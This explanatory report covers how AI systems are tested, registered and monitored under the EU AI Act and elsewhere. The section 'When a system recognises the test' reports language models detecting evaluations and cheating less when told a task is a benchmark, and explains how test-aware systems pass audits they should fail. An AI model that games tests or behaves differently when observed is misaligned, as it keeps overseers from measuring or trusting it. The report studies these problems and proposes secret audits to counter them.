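Even a large enough test can give the wrong answer if the cases in use differ from those tested. Suppose the tumour detector misses 1% of tumours on scans from new machines and 9% on scans from old ones. The maker tests it on a sample in which 90% of the scans come from new machines and finds a miss rate of 1.8%. A hospital where half the scans come from old machines will have a miss rate of 5% with the same software.

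The best-known historical case is a sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model scored hospital patients by their risk of it so that staff could act early. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients from another hospital. They compared the scores of patients at their own hospital with records of who developed sepsis. The model separated high-risk from low-risk patients much less well than Epic's figures suggested. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed most of the sepsis cases and still raised many alerts.

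Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital first. It later released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, which suggests it had come to see differences between hospitals as a real problem. Differences between patients were probably only part of the cause of the gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently.

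Epic had no obvious reason to want a mismatch, but a company that describes its own future users has an incentive to describe users whose cases are easy. deVadoss's Proposition 1 addresses this incentive in a setting where a firm declares what mixture of cases its system will face, an auditor tests the system on that mixture, and the firm gains something of value if the system passes. A false declaration can shift the measured failure rate by at most the share of cases it puts in the wrong category, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. In the tumour example, 40% of cases are in the wrong category and the failure rates differ by 8 percentage points, so the limit is 3.2 points, which is exactly the gap between 1.8% and 5%.

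To discourage false declarations, deVadoss proposes a penalty that the authority calculates after release. The authority looks at the cases that really occur and scores the declaration by its squared distance from them. On average this score is lowest for an honest declaration. The firm pays the score multiplied by a weight λ. If there are C types of case, the failure rate that a firm can hide is then at most

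½ × (highest rate − lowest rate) × √(CV/λ)

so a penalty four times as heavy halves the limit. In general, no finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice. A small exaggeration raises the chance of approval in proportion to its size, while the penalty grows only with its square, so a tiny exaggeration nearly always pays.

deVadoss ran this scheme on 500 invented deployments with eight types of case each. Without a penalty, firms whose systems were over the limit won approval 46% of the time. When λ was ten times the value of approval, they succeeded 0.2% of the time, about as often as if they had told the truth.

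The authority would need data on real use to calculate the penalty. deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms and app stores could supply it, which is plausible for a consumer app but much less so for a tool used on hospital scans. The penalty would also apply to a firm that had made an honest but poor forecast. Some systems also change the cases they receive. For example, once applicants learn how a hiring tool ranks CVs, they will rewrite their CVs to suit it. The paper leaves this last problem open.

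### When the metric decides the result

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe an app that claimed to detect melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could reach a similar accuracy by labelling every mole harmless.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose 200 of 100,000 people have melanoma, and we compare a program that never flags anyone with one detector at two settings. The strict setting flags a mole only when the score is high, and the lenient setting flags many more.

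| | People flagged | Melanomas found | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never flags anyone | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none |
| Strict setting | 1,000 | 120 | 99.0% | 60% | 12% |
| Lenient setting | 5,000 | 190 | 95.2% | 95% | 3.8% |

*Recall* is the share of melanomas that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of flagged people who have a melanoma. The useless program has the highest accuracy and the lenient setting has the lowest, but ranking by recall reverses the order. Accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary appointment, which few patients would do.

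A provider could report a combined measure, such as the F-score, which merges precision and recall into one number. This simplifies comparisons but hides which kind of error a system makes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues lean towards reporting the measures separately so that an outsider can see how the provider traded one off against the other. The provider still has to decide how much recall is enough. A detector that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should arguably do better than the dermatologist, but the same detector could be useful with lower recall if it only helps family doctors decide whom to refer.

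The draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is meant to cover how providers select, measure and validate metrics, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the acceptable levels to providers and ultimately to the authorities. Providers must define their metrics before testing, and Annex IV of the AI Act requires them to justify those metrics in the technical documentation. If someone checks that the metrics were defined before the tests were run, these duties should at least prevent a provider from trying several measures and reporting only the most flattering one.

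These columns omit what happens after the software flags a mole, when a tired doctor may overrule it. They also omit the cost of having people do the work instead, as deVadoss notes in a later proposition.

### When a system recognises the test

A tester also assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen deliberately broke this assumption with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced a diesel car's pollution while the test lasted. Advanced language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. This matters for a hiring tool that runs on such a model, but much less for software that has only ever processed scans.

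*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs in an AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This does not show that the model acted differently as a result.

There is less evidence on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), quotes Anthropic's audit of the model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because readers need both to adjust the test results.

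In one small experiment, a model cheated less often when told that its task was part of a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model cheated in 7% of runs. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

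*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, and correct and false descriptions had opposite effects. This may explain part of the disagreement with the LessWrong experiment, where the added line also revealed what the benchmark measured. If a model's guess about the purpose of a test matters this much, testers cannot correct their results by a fixed amount.

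A system that recognises tests can be far more likely to pass them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system fails in 5% of real cases but recognises tests and fails in only 0.5% of those. If it behaved the same way in tests as in real use, it would pass the 299-trial test about once in 4.6 million attempts. At the lower failure rate, it passes 0.995²⁹⁹ of the time, or about 22%. The tester cannot tell it apart from a system that fails in only 0.5% of real cases.

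More trials make this worse, because the tester becomes more confident in the same wrong conclusion. A test with 10,000 trials and the same 1% limit allows 83 failures. The system would produce about 50, so it would pass almost every time.

deVadoss's Proposition 2 offers a way round this, which is to draw the audit secretly from real traffic. Before any cases arrive, an auditor picks at random which ones to examine later and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, much like a sealed envelope. The system handles all cases without being able to tell which of them count. Afterwards the auditor judges the selected cases and opens the envelope, which proves that nobody swapped the awkward ones for easier ones. Since the system cannot treat the audited cases differently, their failure rate is an unbiased estimate of the rate in use. The same cases also show how good the original evaluator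 was, because the authority can compare the evaluator's predicted failure rate with the real one.

The paper compares this with an ordinary test of 400 cases. The limit is again 5%, a system passes with up to 11 failures, and a system that recognises a test case is 60% less likely to fail it. A system with a true failure rate of 6% should not pass, but it passes 74% of the time if it recognises every test case and 8.7% of the time if it recognises half of them, compared with 0.2% under a secret audit. Even with a true failure rate of 8%, a system that recognises every test case passes 37% of the time.

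All of these figures come from simulations. deVadoss did not test any real system and designed the simulations after drafting the propositions, so they illustrate the mathematics but do not confirm it. The 60% is also an assumption, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that for some models the effect would go in the opposite direction. The argument for secrecy still holds, because a secret audit removes the difference between test and use in either direction.

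A secret audit also needs real cases, so it cannot fully replace a test before release, though a firm could run the audit during a limited pilot. Someone independent has to judge the outcomes in a way the system cannot detect. Later biopsies will show whether the system read many of the tumour scans correctly, but an auditor may never find out whether a hiring tool was right to reject an applicant, because nobody learns how good that person would have been at the job.

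### What tests do establish

Most of these difficulties concern claims that failures are rare. Tests are far better at showing that a system is bad, because the tester only needs to see it fail. If a fault affects one case in ten, 29 random trials have a 95% chance of exposing it. An afternoon of testing should reveal that a hiring tool cannot read CVs with two columns, or that a face-recognition system breaks down in poor light. Releasing either system without that testing would be hard to excuse.

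Tests also work well for faults that somebody already suspects. The tester can go straight to the difficult cases, such as old scanners, metal implants or darker-skinned faces, without having to guess how common they will be in use. For the hiring tool, a tester can submit the same CV twice with only the applicant's age changed and compare the scores. This test does not need a correct ranking, because age alone should not move an applicant down the list. A pass shows that the tool handled these particular changes properly, but the tool could still mark down older applicants through something the tester did not change, such as their graduation year.

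Finally, a test provides a baseline for later comparison, if the provider keeps the test cases, the metric, the threshold and the exact version of the system. The provider can then run old and new versions on the same cases and see where the results differ. Because both versions face the same cases, luck in the choice of cases matters much less. A hospital can also compare its own miss rate with the test result, if it counts misses in the same way and allows for the uncertainty in the baseline. Three misses in 300 trials give a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A hospital that sees 2% has no good evidence that anything has gone wrong, while one that sees 6% over several hundred tumours should look for the cause.

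## Registration in official databases

A provider keeps its test results in its own files, and an authority can ask for them only if it knows the system exists. Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act create an EU database so that authorities can find out which systems exist. Providers register their systems before sale, and public bodies register the ones they use.

### Who files an entry

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 49* requires a provider, or its authorised representative, to register itself and its system before placing the system on the market. The duty covers Annex III systems, so the maker of the applicant-ranking tool must register, but the maker of the tumour detector need not, since medical devices have a separate EU database, EUDAMED. A provider must also register an Annex III system that it considers not high-risk under Article 6(3).

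Public authorities, and anyone acting for them, must register their own use of a high-risk system before it starts. A city council that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants must file an entry, but a supermarket chain using the same tool need not. The chain may register voluntarily, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*. Article 26(8) also puts some pressure on vendors to register, because public bodies must not use a high-risk system that they find missing from the database.

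According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a prototype of the database, the provider first proves its identity with documents that differ between member states. It then fills in an online form for each system and supplies the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Neither Article 49 nor Article 71 requires an authority to examine the entry before the provider starts selling, so the procedure checks the provider's identity more carefully than the content of the entry.

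### What an entry contains

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* gives the current list of fields, which vary by type of system. Article 49(4) removes several of them for police, migration, asylum and border-control systems.

| Field | Ordinary high-risk system | System claimed to be exempt | High-risk system for police, migration or borders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
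| Trade name and identifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and operating logic, in brief | Yes | No | No |
| Exemption relied on | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |
| Status: on the market, withdrawn from it or recalled | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notified body's certificate, if there is one | Yes | No | No |
| Member states where the system is available | Yes | No | Yes |
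| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Visible to the public | Yes | Yes | No |

The instructions are probably the most informative item for an outsider. Article 13 requires them to include the system's accuracy and known limitations, so a rejected applicant could read about those of the ranking tool, though only as the vendor describes them.

A public deployer's entry links to the provider's. It also summarises the deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment and, where the law requires one, its data protection impact assessment. An applicant to the city council can therefore find out which tool the council uses and what risks the council identified, but an applicant to the supermarket chain usually can't.

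The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, which would let a researcher download the entries for every hiring tool and compare their declared purposes. Providers also register tests in real-world conditions, but only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see those entries unless the provider agrees to publish them.

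### Restricted and national entries

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can open. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the police's surveillance tools could help people evade them. But the restricted entries also contain less information, and the need to keep them from the public does not explain that. Even a supervisor with full access will find no description of a face-recognition system's operating logic and no certificate. If a police force registers its use of the system, its entry leaves out both impact assessments.

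*Annex II*, published by Statewatch, an organisation that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reproduces the original list of fields. Comparing it with the current text reveals a drafting slip. For police systems that the provider considers exempt, Article 49(4) still requires point 9 of Section B, the list of member states, although the 2026 amendment deleted that point. The article does not require point 6, which names the exemption, so a supervisor can see that a provider considers its police tool exempt but has to ask on what ground.

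Providers of AI safety components for critical infrastructure (road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity) register them nationally instead. The one-sentence rule in Article 49(5) does not specify what a national entry must contain or who may read it.

### Systems that providers consider exempt

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. A provider that decides its CV software performs only a "narrow procedural task" avoids the high-risk requirements without outside approval. Under the original Act, it had to record that decision in the database and summarise its reasons.

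In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). Industry largely welcomed the idea, according to *A view from Brussels* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Civil-society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026 that kept the duty to register, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

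The final amendment instead shortened the entry by deleting the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. The European Parliament and Council called registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but wanted a lighter form for systems that pose no significant risk. The provider must still document its full assessment before sale, and national authorities can request that documentation.

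Keeping the registration was the more important choice, because without it an authority would have to find the software before it could question the exemption. Article 80 lets authorities use the database when choosing which exemption claims to check, and an entry gives them a name and an address to start from.

The case for deleting the two fields is weaker, because a provider that has already written a full assessment can summarise it in a few minutes. The summary might have said that the software only sorts CVs by date of arrival, and a reader could have checked that against the sales brochure. Without the two fields, the entry gives only the legal condition, and a Spanish authority cannot tell from it whether anyone sells the software in Spain.

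### A duty without a finished database

The duty to register has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but like the monitoring duties, it does not yet cover any Annex III system, because none is legally high-risk until December 2027.

Henning (2026) reported in the Euractiv article *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the European Commission would not establish the register until the second half of 2027. A prototype is already online. In August 2026 its *Deployments* page showed 22 results, including an education system called "VisionAI 3000" listed as registered by both The Hague's police and a Stockholm border agency on 18 June. These results are almost certainly test data, so they are not reliable evidence of AI use.

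Even the finished database will miss many systems at first, because designs already on sale before December 2027 are exempt. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model reached the market, so a company that sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to new customers without registering it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

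The European Commission's prototype, the *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, will lawfully omit most private deployers, AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and older designs. The description on its welcome page, "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", therefore overstates its coverage.

### Registration after a review

China has one register that mainly records what companies file and another that a service can enter only after a review. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, cover services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public, such as news feeds and short-video apps. A company must file within ten working days of starting the service, so the algorithm is usually running before the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has read the filing.

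The filing describes the algorithm's type and field of use and includes a security self-assessment. The public sees a shorter version that names the company and product and briefly explains how the algorithm works and what it is for. The regulator published the first 30 entries in August 2022, and by 2025 the lists, including those for synthetic media, contained thousands of entries.

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment as well as the algorithm filing. In practice, before public launch, the company submits the assessment, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data to the regulator's provincial office. Officials can also question the model themselves and require the company to change it. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing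 models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others on politically sensitive questions.

TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. A national standard has since replaced the document. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

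Entry in this register is therefore limited evidence of performance. A model that gives 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions passes. By the method used for the tumour detector, that result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 12% on questions like those in the bank, which the company writes itself. Because many of the questions concern political content, a pass is poor evidence that the model gives sound medical advice or treats job applicants fairly.

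The regulator had announced 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the number has kept growing. Apps that only call a model that has already passed can use a lighter local registration. The public list of filed services gives little more than the name of the model, the company, the province and the date. So a member of the public learns less about a chatbot from China's list than about a hiring tool from an EU entry, although the Chinese authorities have seen much more than an EU authority will find in the EU database.

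The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists AI-enabled medical devices after it has authorised them. Companies do not file anything to join the list. FDA staff compile it, mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of the agency's decisions. The list had more than 1,200 devices in July 2025. The FDA warns that it is not comprehensive, so a device missing from the list may still be authorised and contain AI.

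A tumour detector's presence on the list shows that the FDA has reviewed it. Most listed devices reached the market as "substantially equivalent" to an older device, which does not always require a new clinical study. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, 81.6% did not report their ages, and fewer than half gave detailed performance results. Some of the missing information may be in the confidential applications, but hospitals cannot consult those to check whether a device was tested on patients like their own.

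### How many systems go missing

The best measurement of missing entries comes from the Netherlands, whose government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. When the Netherlands Court of Audit studied AI in central government in 2024, it asked 70 organisations about their AI systems instead of relying on the register. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the register.

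Registration was not yet a legal duty, and some of the systems were still experiments, so the EU database should have a registration rate above 5%. But these were public bodies with no trade secrets to protect, under a government that had publicly promised openness. It will be harder to get a small software company to register if it has never heard of Article 49.

A formal requirement to publish records may not help much by itself. British government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since 2024. In January 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records.

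An authority can estimate how many systems are missing from a database with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the EU database lists 200 hiring tools. Without consulting it, inspectors search trade fairs and vendors' websites and find 40 tools, 25 of which turn out to be registered. The database then seems to cover about 25/40, or 62.5%, of the market, which implies a total of about 320 tools. The method assumes that registered and unregistered tools are equally easy to find. Companies that advertise openly are probably also more likely to register, in which case the true total is higher.

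### Using an entry

An accurate entry in the EU database shows that a system exists, which provider is responsible for it, and what purpose the provider has declared. This is enough to contradict a vendor that registered a tool for ranking people and later describes it as a filing aid. The entry does not show how well the tool ranks people. An ordinary entry for a high-risk system includes a declaration of conformity, and perhaps a certificate, but registration adds no test to the evidence supporting them.

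The database is more useful once something has gone wrong. If the hiring tool turns out to mark down older applicants, an authority can look up the provider, see in which member states the tool is available and contact every public body that has registered its use. It cannot find the private employers this way, who are likely to be most of the customers, so it needs the provider's sales records to identify them.

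An authority could count the hiring tools in the database and find that it has 200 to supervise but only three inspectors who understand them. But the database doesn't record how widely each tool is used, so a tool that a single employer has tried out and one that ranks a million applicants a year each count as one entry.

Some entries will also go out of date. Annex VIII requires providers to keep the information current, but it sets no deadline for updates and no date on which an entry lapses. If a start-up goes bankrupt, its hiring tool could remain listed as "on the market" for years. When a notified body has issued a certificate, the provider must enter its expiry date, but hiring tools have no such certificate. Asking providers to confirm each entry every year would take little effort and would reveal many of the abandoned ones.

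A vague statement of purpose may not show what a system does. "Supports recruitment" could describe a program that books interviews or one that decides who gets them. For an ordinary high-risk system, a reader can check the instructions for use, which should be more specific. For a system that its provider considers exempt, the database contains no instructions and no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons. The authority therefore has to request the provider's assessment to find out what the software does.

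## Monitoring systems in use

An entry in the EU database describes a system as its provider saw it when filing. Afterwards, hospitals buy new scanners, employers change what they look for in staff, and users find shortcuts. A system that passed its tests in January may be failing by June, even if the software has not changed. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to look for such changes.

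### The monitoring loop

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires a provider to actively collect, document and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The provider uses these data to judge whether the system still meets the Section 2 requirements. It can scale the effort to the technology and the risk. Where relevant, it must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems. For an applicant-ranking tool, these could include the chatbots that applicants use to write their CVs.

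Monitoring starts with a plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so has to exist before sale. Each month, the maker of the ranking tool might compare the share of applicants over 50 in the tool's top fives with their share of all applicants. Its plan could use the pre-release test results as the baseline, state how large a gap will trigger an investigation, and name the person who decides what happens next.

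The original Act required the Commission to set a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, in an implementing act that would have bound every provider. The European Union's 2026 amendment removed that power and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a template that the preamble describes as voluntary. According to the preamble, the Commission should impose uniform conditions only where strictly necessary, and providers can now fit monitoring to their own organisation.

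If ten vendors of hiring tools define "failure" in ten different ways, an authority can't tell from their monitoring which tool performs worst. A short binding list of common items, such as the number of uses, would have avoided this. The rest could have stayed flexible, since a form designed for tumour detectors would suit hiring tools badly. Makers of medical devices, who already monitor their products under device law, can add the AI Act's elements to their existing plans if the result protects people equally well.

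Most of the data for monitoring a system in use come from customers. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to monitoring, but it gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. The maker of a hiring tool must therefore decide which events are relevant. If the tool's log records its rankings but not whom the employer interviewed, nobody can later work out what effect the rankings had.

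Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must also monitor the tool in line with the instructions for use, inform the provider "where relevant", and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article covers the sensitive operational data of police forces, so the maker of a face-recognition system may never learn about some of the system's worst errors.

Checking for bias against disabled applicants or an ethnic group requires data on disability or ethnicity, which EU law protects closely. The European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act to let providers and deployers use such data to detect bias, but only if no alternative, such as synthetic data, would work. One condition is that no other party gets access to the data, so an employer apparently could not send them to the vendor. It would have to compare the groups itself and send the vendor the result,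 which the article does not require.

An employer may also have little to gain from monitoring an AI system. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) modelled a customer that monitors a system because evidence of harm helps it recover its losses from the vendor. A switching cost of s divides the share it can recover by 1 + s, since a customer that cannot easily leave has less leverage over the vendor. The customer then monitors less and produces less evidence, so the vendor spends less on preventing harm. In the paper's worked example, cutting s from 9 to 1 roughly triples the customer's monitoring and lowers the probability of harm from 37% to 27%. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible for an employer that has built its recruitment around one product. Incident reporting helps in the model because it gives the regulator evidence that the vendor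 does not control.

Article 72 sets no threshold for how much worse a system may get, or how sure the provider must be, before the provider has to act. Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system immediately if it has reason to think the system no longer complies. A provider that never sets its own threshold can therefore go a long time without having reason to think so. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority.

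### What can change after release

| What changes | Example | Visible without knowing the true outcomes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs | A hospital replaces its scanners and the images look different | Usually |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | In a recession, people with the same income and debts default on loans more often | No |
| How people use the system | Recruiters who once read every CV now read only the top five | Partly, if the logs record what people do with the output |

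Changes in inputs are the easiest to find. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital using triage software during an outbreak of respiratory disease that mainly affects older people. The patients no longer resemble those in the training data. Simply comparing ages would reveal this within days, but not whether the software triages older patients badly. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check outcomes.

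Monitoring inputs may not reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In a recession, for example, loan applications can look the same as before, and a credit-scoring system gives them the same scores. The system's confidence does not reveal the change either, because it reflects the relation the system learned from older data. The lender discovers the change when borrowers stop paying.

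A change in how people use the software can do harm even when the software performs exactly as it did in the tests. Suppose a hospital buys the tumour detector to double-check its doctors' readings, and after a year the doctors stop reading scans that the software leaves unmarked. The software misses the same share of tumours as before, but nobody now catches the ones it misses. Records of how long doctors spend reading scans and how often they overrule the software could reveal this change.

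### How long an alarm takes

Suppose customers use a tool 1,000 times a day and it causes one harmful failure in 10,000 uses, or one every ten days. Then the failure rate doubles. The provider wants an alarm that goes off falsely at most 5% of the time and catches the doubling at least 80% of the time.

The provider needs to count failures for 91 days, during which it expects 9.1 failures at the old rate and 18.2 at the new one. If failures occur independently, so that the count follows a Poisson distribution, the total reaches 15 about 4.5% of the time at the old rate and about 80% of the time at the new rate. The provider therefore sets the alarm at 15.

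This assumes that somebody reports every failure. If users report only some of them, the provider has to wait until it has the same number of reports:

| Share of failures reported | Time needed | Harmful failures in that time, at the new rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 91 days | 18 |
| Half | 6 months | 36 |
| One in ten | 30 months | 181 |

The normal approximation found in many textbooks gives slightly shorter times, about 80 days with full reporting and 26 months with one failure in ten reported. At the lower reporting rate, on either calculation, a customer that keeps logs for the minimum six months will have deleted most of the evidence before the alarm. Reporting habits can also change. If a newspaper story leads users to report one failure in five instead of one in ten, the provider sees the same rise in reports as if the tool had become twice as dangerous.

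Some outcomes become known only after a long delay. A missed tumour may not come to light until the patient's next scan a year later, so the provider may not have complete figures for a 91-day period until 15 months after it began. Other outcomes can never be observed, such as how a rejected applicant would have performed in the job. Acting on a correct output can also hide that it was correct. If a sepsis alert leads to prompt treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may show a false alarm.

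The calculation also relies on knowing that customers use the tool 1,000 times a day. A rise from fifteen failures last quarter to thirty this quarter could mean that the tool has got worse, or that twice as many hospitals have bought it. American regulators have this problem with driverless cars. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Only the robotaxi company Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that the industry has no common standard for measuring safety claims.

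A provider can detect a change sooner by pooling data from its customers. With ten hospitals at 1,000 uses a day each, it would detect a doubling of the rate across all of them in about nine days. But pooling delays detection of a fault at a single hospital. If the rate doubles at only one of the ten, the combined rate rises from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, and the pooled test would take about 21 months to detect the change. Testing that hospital's data separately would take three months, so it is sensible to monitor both pooled and individual data.

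Checking more often also raises the risk of false alarms. A provider that runs a 5% test every quarter on a sound tool can expect a false alarm about once in five years, and more often if it tests every day. Some running tests avoid this problem. In one simulation, deVadoss used such a test to check every case while keeping the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. The system's failure rate jumped from 2% to either 20% or 8% halfway through 2,000 cases. The test caught the jump to 20% every time, after 55 cases on average. It caught the jump to 8% in only 45% of runs before the cases ran out, with an average delay of 490 cases.

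### Counting the cost of the alternative

After an alarm, the hospital or employer may have to decide whether to return to doing the work by hand. deVadoss's Proposition 5 concerns how the choice of statistics can bias this decision.

Suppose the system has deteriorated and now fails in a share p₁ of tasks. People fail less often, in a share p_f, but using them costs an extra f per task, on a scale where one failure costs 1. Over T tasks, going back to people prevents (p₁ − p_f)T failures and costs fT. Keeping the system is therefore better overall when

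f > p₁ − p_f

A failure count that ignores f always makes withdrawal look better, because failures fall however much the people cost. In the simulation where the system deteriorates to 20% and people fail 1% of the time, the break-even value of f is 0.19. Withdrawing the system after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 219.9 to 40.6. The total loss fell by 37.7 with f at 0.15 but rose by 9.5 with f at 0.20. An authority that watched only the failure count would have seen the same improvement in both cases.

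The algebra is elementary, as deVadoss says, but it matters most where failures are rare. The tool above has two harmful failures in 10,000 uses. If people doing the same task never made a mistake, and each harmful failure cost €100,000, withdrawing the tool would prevent an average of €20 of harm per use. Paying somebody €30 to do each task would cost more than the failures it prevents. Whether an authority should accept the harm to save the money is a separate question, especially when the person harmed is not the one who saves the €30.

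deVadoss would have authorities record how often people take over and what that costs. Estimating f is difficult, because it includes harm as well as wages. If radiologists have to read every scan again, some patients wait longer for a diagnosis.

The proposition also depends on people failing less often than the deteriorated system. The figures on driverless cars suggest that people could fail more often. In that case, a count of all failures would correctly support keeping the system, but a register that lists only AI failures would still show an improvement after the system was withdrawn.

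### The record of driverless cars

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, a difference of 841 crashes over the distance driven.

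Waymo counts its own crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police.

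That correction helps Waymo, but without it the human rate would drop to about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, a category to which it applies no correction.

For years, the obvious objection to Waymo's safety figures was that the company had produced them itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quoted an observer who agreed that outside analysis would be more credible but said nobody had done it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did one in July 2026. Its researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human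 drivers in the same places. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

The two analyses agree closely on injuries, but they are not fully independent because both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The IIHS results vary more between cities. The overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable may explain some of the variation.

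Other critics dispute the benchmark because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes a stricter standard proposed by the safety researcher Phil Koopman, a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Insurance claims provide a partial answer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the comparison doesn't show how Waymo's cars perform against careful drivers.

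There is less evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, based on about three crashes compared with 58. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more serious crashes per mile than New York's existing for-hire vehicles. Miller, who writes the Changing Lanes newsletter, rejects the claim. With so few serious crashes, one or two more or fewer would change any such comparison considerably.

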